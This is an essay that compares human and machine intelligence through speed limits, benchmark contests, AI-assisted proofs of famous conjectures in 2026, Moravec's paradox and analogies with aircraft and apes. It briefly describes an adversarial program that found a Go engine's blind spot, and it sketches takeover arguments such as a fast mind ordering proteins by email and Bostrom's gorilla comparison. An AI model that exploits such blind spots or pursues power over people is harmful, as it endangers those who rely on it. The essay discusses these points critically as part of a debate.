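Raising the speedup from a thousandfold to a millionfold makes almost no difference in either case. The same law applies to parts of the Bun project. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies of Claude took about two days to write the first version, which did not yet work. If they had written it instantly, the eleven-day project would still have taken about nine days.

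Kevin Kelly, who also rejects a single scale of intelligence, argues against the idea that fast machines would quickly transform the world. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, he thinks slower processes would soon hold up progress however fast the machines thought.

Kelly is right that such delays would matter, but the amount of slow work is not always fixed. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a very fast mind that designs proteins, orders them from laboratories by email and waits about a week for the results. At a million times human speed, that week would feel like 19,000 years, which leaves plenty of time to look for a quicker way. For example, suppose a project needs 45 weeks of thinking and five experiments that take a week each. Infinitely fast thinking reduces it from 50 weeks to five, a tenfold speed-up. If the thinker can also work out how to learn everything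 it needs from one experiment, the project takes one week, a 50-fold speed-up. Vinge's dog would still need all five experiments, because the second gain requires thinking good enough to replace four of them.

The limit also varies a lot between fields. Proving a theorem is almost entirely thinking, so a faster mind could do it many times faster. A medical trial that has to follow its patients for five years will take five years however fast anyone thinks.

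## What comparisons of performance show

Speed matters little if the results are poor. A more direct way to compare people with machines is to give both the same task and see which does it better. Machines have won many such contests, including some at tasks people once thought only a human mind could do. What a win shows about intelligence depends on what else the winner can do and whether the contest was fair.

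### From chess to medical diagnosis

Deep Blue beat Kasparov narrowly in 1997, by 3½ points to 2½, but machines have pulled much further ahead since. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, from 2014, is the highest any person has reached, while rating lists for chess programs put the best at around 3,600. By the standard formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. The estimate is rough, because programs earn their ratings by playing one another rather than people. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in "Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025) that machines did not reach human-level chess on any exact day, but that they had reached it by the time one could crush the world champion.

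In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one. Go programs have improved since, but in 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest. Researchers had trained another program to look for weaknesses, and Pelrine copied that program's method of slowly encircling a group of stones. Most human players would have seen the danger, but the program he played against did not react. A program that can beat every person who plays normally can therefore still lose to an amateur who knows its weakness.

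Machines took longer to succeed at conversation. In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran Turing's imitation game with a judge, a person and a machine. After five minutes of typed conversation, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, according to Erika Johnson's article for the university. They were right only 27% of the time, far below the maximum of 70% that Turing had predicted. But GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a young introvert who used slang. Without that instruction, judges picked it 36% of the time. A machine that people couldn't tell from a human would score 50%, so 73% means that the model fitted the judges' idea of a human better than the real humans did.

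*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. That score was low partly because the organisers had rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools. School mathematics gives a clearer comparison with people. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, got perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to NDTV, 7 of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores.

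Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026 and described by Microsoft AI in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, is closer to ordinary professional work. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases. They started with only some of the facts and had to ask questions and order tests, as a doctor does with a new patient. The table shows how often they reached the right diagnosis.

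| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

This is strong evidence that the system reasons better than a generalist about written cases. Part of its lead on the hard cases may come from comparing it with generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. But the system was also 33 percentage points ahead on the more typical cases. Simulated cases leave out part of a doctor's job, such as examining the patient.

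### The Riemann hypothesis

A model's training data may include the answers to an exam, but nobody has the answer to an open problem, so a machine that solves one can't have memorised the solution. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes how quickly such results arrived in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about points in a plane, is false | OpenAI model |
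| July | The Jacobian conjecture in algebra is false | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude |
| 23 November | Proofs of VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI |

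Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, thanked his "close friend fable" (Claude Fable 5) for working on the Jacobian conjecture during the World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes get rarer among larger numbers. One can estimate how many there are up to some number n by pretending that each number x is prime with probability 1 ÷ ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, and adding up the probabilities. For the first million numbers this gives about 78,627, and the true count is 78,498. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains the easiest version of the hypothesis, which is that the error in this estimate never grows much faster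 than the square root of n. The error here is 129, well below 1,000, the square root of a million. But no amount of checking could rule out a much larger error further on.

Alpöge started in an easier area of mathematics, then directed the search towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check whether each step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks that they completed within a day:

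1. The statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the wording, which is part of Lean's standard library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not some similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

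Nobody therefore has to take Anthropic's word for the result. But the proof may not have been beyond human ability. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, a person proved the result first, although very few people could have done so.

### VP ≠ VNP

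The other November result shows that one kind of calculation has no shortcut. For a square table of numbers with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, the *determinant* is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The *permanent* has a plus sign instead, so it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For a table with 20 rows, writing out either quantity in full takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, but a well-known method finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) explains that no comparable method exists for the permanent. Computer scientists had tried since the late 1970s to prove that none could exist, at least using only addition and multiplication.

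Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day, both with Lean code. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that they prove the required number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n, the number of rows. The best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, far more than the proofs require, so the exact number needed is still unknown. Aaronson also notes that neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that mathematicians had developed to attack a closely related question; the AI systems found a more direct route.

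A day later, OpenAI settled how the number of steps needed to multiply two such tables grows with their size, n. The school method takes about n³ steps, and the best possible method takes about n^2.25. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the proof that no method can do better than by the number itself. He had never expected such a proof to be much easier than resolving P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science.

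### Moravec's paradox

The models that do well at mathematics do less well at controlling a body. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in only 61 of 100 attempts, although it had the highest or joint highest score on each of the three ARC-AGI tests. Systems designed specifically for robots may do better.

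The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Researchers could fairly easily get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but found it difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This contrast became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless despite requiring an enormous amount of processing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and people do it slowly and badly, so it feels hard. If he is right, we can't reliably judge how difficult a task is for a machine by how difficult it feels to us.

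The early history of AI fits his account. According to The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, the rule-based systems of the 1960s to the early 2000s were good at proving theorems but ineffective in most other domains. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), written by a robotics group, makes a similar point about language models. ChatGPT can write a sonnet on demand, which was one of Turing's own sample tasks, but the group thinks something profound is still missing. An elephant will never write one, yet it can cross rough ground and pick up a peanut.

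Moravec's paradox does not always hold, though. Conversation also feels effortless to people, and it was one of the hardest tasks for computers for decades, until developers trained models on huge amounts of text. There is no equally large record of what people's muscles do when they tie a shoelace. If a lack of data explains much of the gap in physical skills, that gap should shrink as companies collect more.

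People also have an advantage in consistency. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. He has 190 kiwis, regardless of their size. Several models did much worse on problems like this than on the original versions. Those models are now old, but the Go program's blind spot was the same kind of failure.

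Two test-takers can have the same score but differ in consistency. Suppose each solves 60 of 100 problems, but one solves the 60 easiest while the other's successes are scattered across all levels of difficulty. Only the first test-taker's score lets us predict which new problems they will solve. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* therefore proposes separate measures of capability and generality, and applies them to humans, animals and AI systems. A machine's successes may look scattered partly because people made the mistake Moravec warned about and ranked the problems by how hard they are for humans.

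Machines are also bad at explaining their proofs. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Masullo's draft is less than half a per cent as long.

### The debate in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence, sorted the evidence into three tiers rather than relying on a single test. In Johnson's summary, the lowest tier is the level of the Turing test and requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires achievements such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.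 Chen and colleagues held that the leading models already met the lower two standards, and that the top one was unnecessary because hardly any humans meet it either.

Their reasoning is an *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer their intelligence from what they say and do. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", they wrote, in a passage that Daily Nous quotes. Memorised answers could explain a high score on one exam, but they are a much worse explanation of success at hundreds of different tasks, some of them new.

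Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the conclusion to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. But inferring intelligence from behaviour does not require that theory. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates what intelligence is from how we could detect it. Behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence even if intelligence is something more than behaviour. Tim Maudlin, who invoked the lookup table against Chen and colleagues, also uses inference to the best explanation, but he reaches the opposite conclusion because he counts a machine's origin as evidence.

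Daniel Story raised a different problem in a comment on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks humans can do. They later dismissed the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, and pointed out that the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Story replied that their own definition was already based on humans, and that controlling a body may be one of the tasks it covers. Hawking's example shows that a thinker doesn't need to move much, but it doesn't settle whether a system that often fails to control a simulated robot can do almost everything a human mind does.

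The psychologist Gary Marcus and two colleagues argued, in a short reply in *Nature* and a longer version online (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*), that developers can train models for particular tests, so high scores overstate what the models can do elsewhere. They also argued that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a 2025 study, people and language models often reached the same verdict on the reliability of news sources but used different criteria. When there was little evidence, people tended to become less confident, whereas the models often gave a confident answer anyway.

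The pigeon example is a good reason not to draw broad conclusions from one task. It is a weaker objection to Chen and colleagues' argument, which rests on many tasks. A pigeon that could also discuss the photographs, take its own photographs of people and explain its choices would be much harder to dismiss.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objected that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes that we judge by their outputs. He argued that only the human mind is a black box, because we know that a language model works by statistically predicting the next token. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain the model's behaviour without assuming that it is intelligent. To establish that a machine is intelligent, he wrote, we would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

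No machine could meet that standard, and perhaps no person could either. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, people would fail Vannacci's test but be just as intelligent as before. A mechanism and an ability can both explain the same result. A calculator gives the right answer because its transistors switch in a certain pattern, and also because it can multiply. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't tell us why it predicts the tokens of a correct proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci is right that people and machines are in different positions in one respect, because developers can inspect a model's training data. If they find the answer there, memorisation becomes the better explanation.

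### What has changed since February 2026

Some of the factual claims that Marcus and his colleagues made are now out of date. They wrote that language models struggle with reasoning over long periods, but copies of Claude have since translated the half-million lines of Bun in 11 days, and Claude has helped to produce a 17-million-line proof.

Marcus and his colleagues also played down the early mathematical results. AI systems had by then solved some of Paul Erdős's open problems, but they replied that some of these were open only because few people had tried them, and that the solutions mainly came from searching and recombining known techniques. Lack of attention can't explain the results since May, because the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. As late as August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* correctly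 reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

It is harder to say whether the new proofs only recombine old techniques. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP include an intricate and much less familiar step before ending with an argument that Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain problems, seems more original. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and she found the paper almost impossible to read. Human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, so even a proof that used only known techniques would be an achievement by ordinary standards.

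Models still partly depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes. Alpöge chose the problem and steered the search. But in November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a fast method for a basic network problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three checked and simplified the result.

These comparisons don't settle other claims. Models that succeed in mathematics, where a computer can check each step, may still be overconfident when they have little evidence. Marcus and his colleagues also cited an estimate that AI would raise economic productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which nobody can test yet. Models still don't usually start their own projects. Chen and colleagues accepted this and compared models to the Oracle of Delphi, who answered only when asked.

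### What makes a comparison fair

"Better than humans" is meaningless unless we specify which humans. *Humanity's Last Exam* covers so many specialist subjects that no one person could answer most of it. A score of 74.2% is therefore far above any individual's, but a team with one expert for each subject might do better. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* treats cooperation as the foundation of human intelligence. This is a reason to compare machines with groups as well as individuals, rather than to stop comparing them with humans.

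Time and tools can also change the result. When Google DeepMind's system reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, it took up to three days on some problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. People had also translated the problems into Lean for it. This proved that the machine could solve the problems, but not that it could have won a silver medal under the students' rules. The doctors in Microsoft's study had reference materials, which makes that comparison more like real practice.

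A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* wanted the contestants to have equal energy and space as well. He compared the present contests to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring its path against a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. Equal energy makes sense for measuring efficiency, but is irrelevant to a patient who wants the right diagnosis. The projectile flies poorly mainly because it can't steer, and using less gunpowder wouldn't change that.

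A test is also unfair if one side has seen the answers, a problem called *contamination*. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Contamination is easy to avoid with new problems, such as those in each year's Olympiad, but harder to rule out with published medical cases.

Even a machine that has never seen the answers may get them right for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a neural network that learned to tell harmless skin lesions from cancerous ones with high accuracy. Researchers found that it was more likely to call a lesion cancerous if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors had more often photographed the cancerous ones next to a ruler. Its accuracy therefore partly reflected its ability to detect rulers.

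A system can fail a test even if it has the ability being tested. The psychologist Chaz Firestone discussed this in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). *Competence* is what a system knows or can do in principle, and *performance* is what it does under particular conditions. Someone who knows the rules of grammar may still lose track of a very long sentence because memory is limited. Similarly, a language model that can't count the letters in "strawberry" may be failing because it receives letters in chunks rather than individually.

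Firestone recommended giving people and machines the same constraints. For example, image-recognition programs sometimes label a meaningless pattern as a familiar object. People don't make this mistake, but they are free to say that the pattern looks like nothing, while the program has to choose from a list of labels. In experiments by Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou, people who had to choose from such a list often picked the program's answer, so the mistake was less foreign to human perception than it had seemed. Fairer conditions may also reduce the advantage of machines in other comparisons, such as those in which doctors work through imaginary patients on a screen, which they do not normally do.

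### When a solved task stops counting

AI researchers use the term *AI effect* for the habit of discounting a task once a machine has mastered it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter repeated the computer scientist Larry Tesler's joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. He also predicted in the book that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent.

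Deep Blue proved him wrong. It examined about 200 million positions per second but had none of a human champion's other abilities, so it was reasonable to give chess less weight afterwards. In general, changing the standard is legitimate when a system turns out to be able to do the task without the wider ability the task was supposed to reveal.

Raising the standard just because a machine has met the old one is not legitimate. If most people would fail the new standard, that is a warning sign. Chen and colleagues complained about demands that machines be perfectly reliable or make revolutionary discoveries, which we don't require of a person before calling them intelligent. Denying the result is also a bad response. Aaronson describes people who seize on trivial discrepancies in the Lean code to claim that the proofs have failed. Lowering the standard needs a justification too. Marcus and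 his colleagues objected that some people had redefined AGI as a high score on benchmarks, or as the ability to do most economically useful work, while commercial incentives to claim success were growing.

Choosing a standard in advance makes it harder to change it later to favor either humans or machines. Yudkowsky wrote that proving the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named beforehand as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams thought he could be right, but also that the ability to prove it might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model that solved the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle with a task such as planning a wedding.

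If so, the Riemann hypothesis would be like chess, and it would be fair to give it less weight. But unlike Deep Blue, Claude also holds conversations and writes software. Anyone who expects its abilities to stop there can test this by predicting which tasks the next models will fail.

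## Analogies with vehicles, aircraft and apes

Nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist yet, so people who expect machines to surpass us often argue from cases where one thing already far outdoes another.

AISafety.info's *Human level is not the limit* lists bulldozers that are stronger than us and "airplanes that are much faster", and predicts that machines can similarly become much better than us at solving problems. Other sources mention cars that outrun cheetahs. In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, from *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser called the human level "a minor pit stop" and compared mental tasks instead. Machines are already far better than us at arithmetic, and he saw no reason in principle why they couldn't become far better at general reasoning too.

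Other analogies come from biology. According to the Oxford Martin School's page for Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the fate of gorillas now depends mostly on people, and ours would likewise depend on a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky and Soares note on If Anyone Builds It, their book's website, that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees none. They add that an alien might suspect the committee of bias, but that humans really do have something chimpanzees lack.

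### How to judge an analogy

To judge an analogy, we need to know what the two cases share, whether the shared features produce the result, and whether any difference would prevent it. Suppose your neighbour's cellar flooded last night, and you infer that yours did too. This is a good argument if both houses stand at the same height beside the same river, because those features make cellars flood. It is worthless if the houses have only blue front doors in common. The argument is also weak if your cellar has a pump and your neighbour's doesn't, even if the houses are otherwise identical.

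The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, applied this kind of test to flight. A sceptic in the late nineteenth century could have pointed out that birds, unlike proposed flying machines, flap their wings, regrow their feathers and can soar for long distances by means that people did not then understand. Aircraft turned out not to need any of these abilities. Kokotajlo argues that the main obstacle was getting enough power from an engine for its weight. Using figures an assistant collected on old engines, he found that aircraft first flew at about the time when engines matched bird muscle on this measure.

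He concludes that sceptics who name something that brains have and machines lack must also argue that machines need it and that engineers won't soon work out how to supply it. He suggests that the size of a neural network and the length of its training may matter for AI as engine power did for flight. Larger models with longer training have generally been more capable, which supports this suggestion. But he considers flight only weak evidence about AI, and would like someone to study more cases in which people tried to build something that evolution had already produced.

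Such a study would be useful because the popular examples are all engineering successes. Other examples could give the opposite impression, since nobody has built a machine that grows from a seed.

### Cheetahs, butterflies and a godwit

Machines win easily on top speed:

| | Animal | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On land | Cheetah, about 100 km/h | Thrust SSC, a jet-powered car, 1,228 km/h | 12 |
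| In level flight | Common swift, about 110 km/h | SR-71 aircraft, 3,530 km/h | 32 |

The result is less clear for energy efficiency. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with ten machines by the distance they fly per unit of energy. It also compared them by that distance multiplied by the flyer's weight, since heavier things take more energy to move. The table shows average estimates for both animals and two of the machines.

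| | Metres per kilojoule | Kilograms × metres per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft | 1,490 | 111.7 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |

The butterfly flies over 200 times as far as the Zephyr on the same energy, mainly because it weighs so little. When the comparison accounts for weight, the Zephyr does 50 times better than the albatross.

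An earlier version of the comparison by AI Impacts did not include the Zephyr, and animals led on both measures. Katja Grace summed up that version in *Flights of wonder* as "Evolution mostly won". Adding one aircraft reversed one of the two results, so the comparison is weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve. The figures also leave out the energy the animals get from moving air and the Zephyr gets from sunlight.

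Birds can also fly long distances without stopping, but aircraft can fly farther. In October 2022, a bar-tailed godwit flew about 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days and one hour, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest non-stop migration by a bird*. USGS's *Juvenile bar-tailed godwit "B6" Sets World Record* gives its age as about four months. In 1986, the aircraft Voyager carried two people around the world, about 40,000 km, in nine days without landing or refuelling.

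Godwits still maintain themselves far better than aircraft do. They rebuild their bodies before take-off and live on stored fat during the flight, as Space Daily's *A bar-tailed godwit flew 7,250 miles nonstop from Alaska to New Zealand* (2026) explains. They can also heal wounds, grow new feathers and reproduce, while aircraft need factories to build them and mechanics to repair them.

### Is intelligence more like speed or flight?

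Speed is a single quantity, so we can say that a car is faster than a cheetah without weighing different measures against each other. Intelligence is more like flight, which has many measures, because there is no agreed single scale for intelligence. That cars outrun cheetahs therefore gives us little reason to expect machines to beat us on every measure of intelligence.

We can still make useful comparisons when there are many measures. If 400 people need to cross the Atlantic by tomorrow, a Boeing 747 can take them and no number of butterflies can. Similarly, a machine may be worse than us by some measures and still be much better at designing medicines.

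Learning from few examples is like flying far on little energy. Language models train on far more text than a child hears, and a person who learned that slowly would be severely disabled. Kokotajlo replies that a bird that used as much energy as a plane would probably die quickly, yet planes work fine. Planes can waste energy because people supply them with plenty of fuel, just as developers supply models with plenty of text.

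He also sketched a good objection to his own reply, though he did not endorse it. For some important work, such as leading an army or managing a company, there are few examples to learn from. A slow learner would make serious mistakes, and the world might change before it had learned enough. The comparison with planes is therefore more convincing for skills that a machine can practise easily than for skills where every mistake does serious harm.

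### Whether submarines can swim

In a 1984 talk, *The threats to computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig explain the comparison in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook. English speakers say that planes fly but not that submarines swim, because "swim" has come to mean moving through water by moving parts of the body. The Russian equivalent of "swim" does apply to ships. What a submarine can do doesn't depend on which verb a language uses for it.

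Dijkstra's remark is a good reply to the claim that a machine can't outdo us because it doesn't really think, but it isn't evidence that any machine will outdo us. People sometimes quote him in support of machine intelligence, though he wasn't arguing that machines would surpass us. In the same talk, he mocked John von Neumann's comparisons between computers and brains, and called it a "dogma" that machines can do whatever we do better and more cheaply.

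Searle would deny that "think" is like "swim", because he holds that understanding is a real feature that a machine could lack. Russell and Norvig point out that artificial urea is urea because it has the right physical properties. But they credit the philosopher Daniel Dennett with observing that a perfect chemical copy of a Château Latour wine would not be Château Latour, because nobody made it in the right place in the right way. They think no convention yet settles whether artificial minds are more like the urea or the wine. If intelligence is defined as a capacity, it is like urea. Even if it is more like Château Latour, a perfect copy of it would work just as well, as the copied wine would taste just as good.

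### How much of our advantage is culture?

The analogy with apes is closer in one way than those with vehicles and aircraft, because it compares minds with minds. But in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that much of our advantage over apes comes from culture rather than from better individual brains. By culture he means the skills and knowledge that people learn from one another and improve over generations.

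One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. In 1861 the explorers ran short of food in a place where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They copied the local practice of making flour from a fern called nardoo but left out steps that make it safe to eat, and they grew weaker despite eating plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, while a third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had human brains but lacked the knowledge they needed. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on machine superintelligence, goes further, arguing that nobody could have accomplished any of humanity's impressive intellectual feats from scratch, and that a person who grew up alone in a forest would be no more likely than a chimpanzee to win a Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

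In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. The testers were human, which may have helped the children on the social tasks. Still, the results suggest that young children reason about objects roughly as well as chimpanzees do, but are much better at learning from others.

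Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes raised among people don't acquire it as children do. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. Gua learned to use a spoon and obey spoken commands but never said a word.

A simple model shows how a small difference between brains could become an enormous difference in knowledge. Suppose each generation invents one new skill and passes on a fixed share, r, of all its skills. The number of skills eventually settles at 1 ÷ (1 − r).

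| Share of skills passed on | Skills in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Every generation in this model is equally inventive. Raising the share from 90% to 99% is a small improvement in learning, but it leads to ten times as many skills.

If something like this happened to our ancestors, the gap between us and apes is a poor guide to what slightly better brains would do for machines. Our ancestors gained a lot when they became able to accumulate knowledge, but machines can't gain the same advantage over us because we already have it. We could also learn from a machine's discoveries, at least when we can understand them, whereas gorillas can't learn from our books. But machines can learn from everything we have written, and copies of a program can pass on a skill without losing any of it. In the model, this raises the share to 100%, and the number of skills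 then grows without limit.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the Spanish conquistadors and other groups used relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate people whose brains were much like their own. The Spaniards also had local allies, and epidemics killed many of their opponents. The example supports the view that a small advantage can be decisive. But it also shows that one group can dominate another without being more intelligent, so our power over gorillas does not measure how much more intelligent we are.

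### Does the gorilla prove anything?

Kelly rejects a single scale of intelligence. On his blog, The Technium, he calls the ladder with animals below us and AI above us "mythical". But humans are better than chimpanzees at chemistry whether or not such a ladder exists.

The blogger Mike Brock (2026) raises a more damaging objection in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. He writes that the gorilla "supplies a picture of helplessness" but does not establish which abilities would put us in its position. Someone who uses the comparison still has to say what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who might resist. Brock complains that popular versions go from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing" without defending each step.

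The last of these steps is particularly doubtful if it relies on experience with living things. *The Selfish Machine* notes that if intelligent aliens wanted to dominate us, a natural explanation would be that they too had evolved by natural selection. Machines have a different origin, so anyone who expects them to seek power needs another reason.

One could reply to Brock that the comparison is meant to show only that such a gap is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had already limited their claim in this way in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, granting that gains in intelligence may not translate directly into power. This reply does not work for Bostrom's sentence about gorillas, which is about power and therefore needs a mechanism.

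The comparison with apes isn't enough to support even the limited claim. The gap between us and chimpanzees shows that brains made of the same kinds of cells can differ enormously in what they make possible. But that gap could be just as large if human intelligence were the highest possible, so it doesn't show whether anything could be more intelligent than we are.
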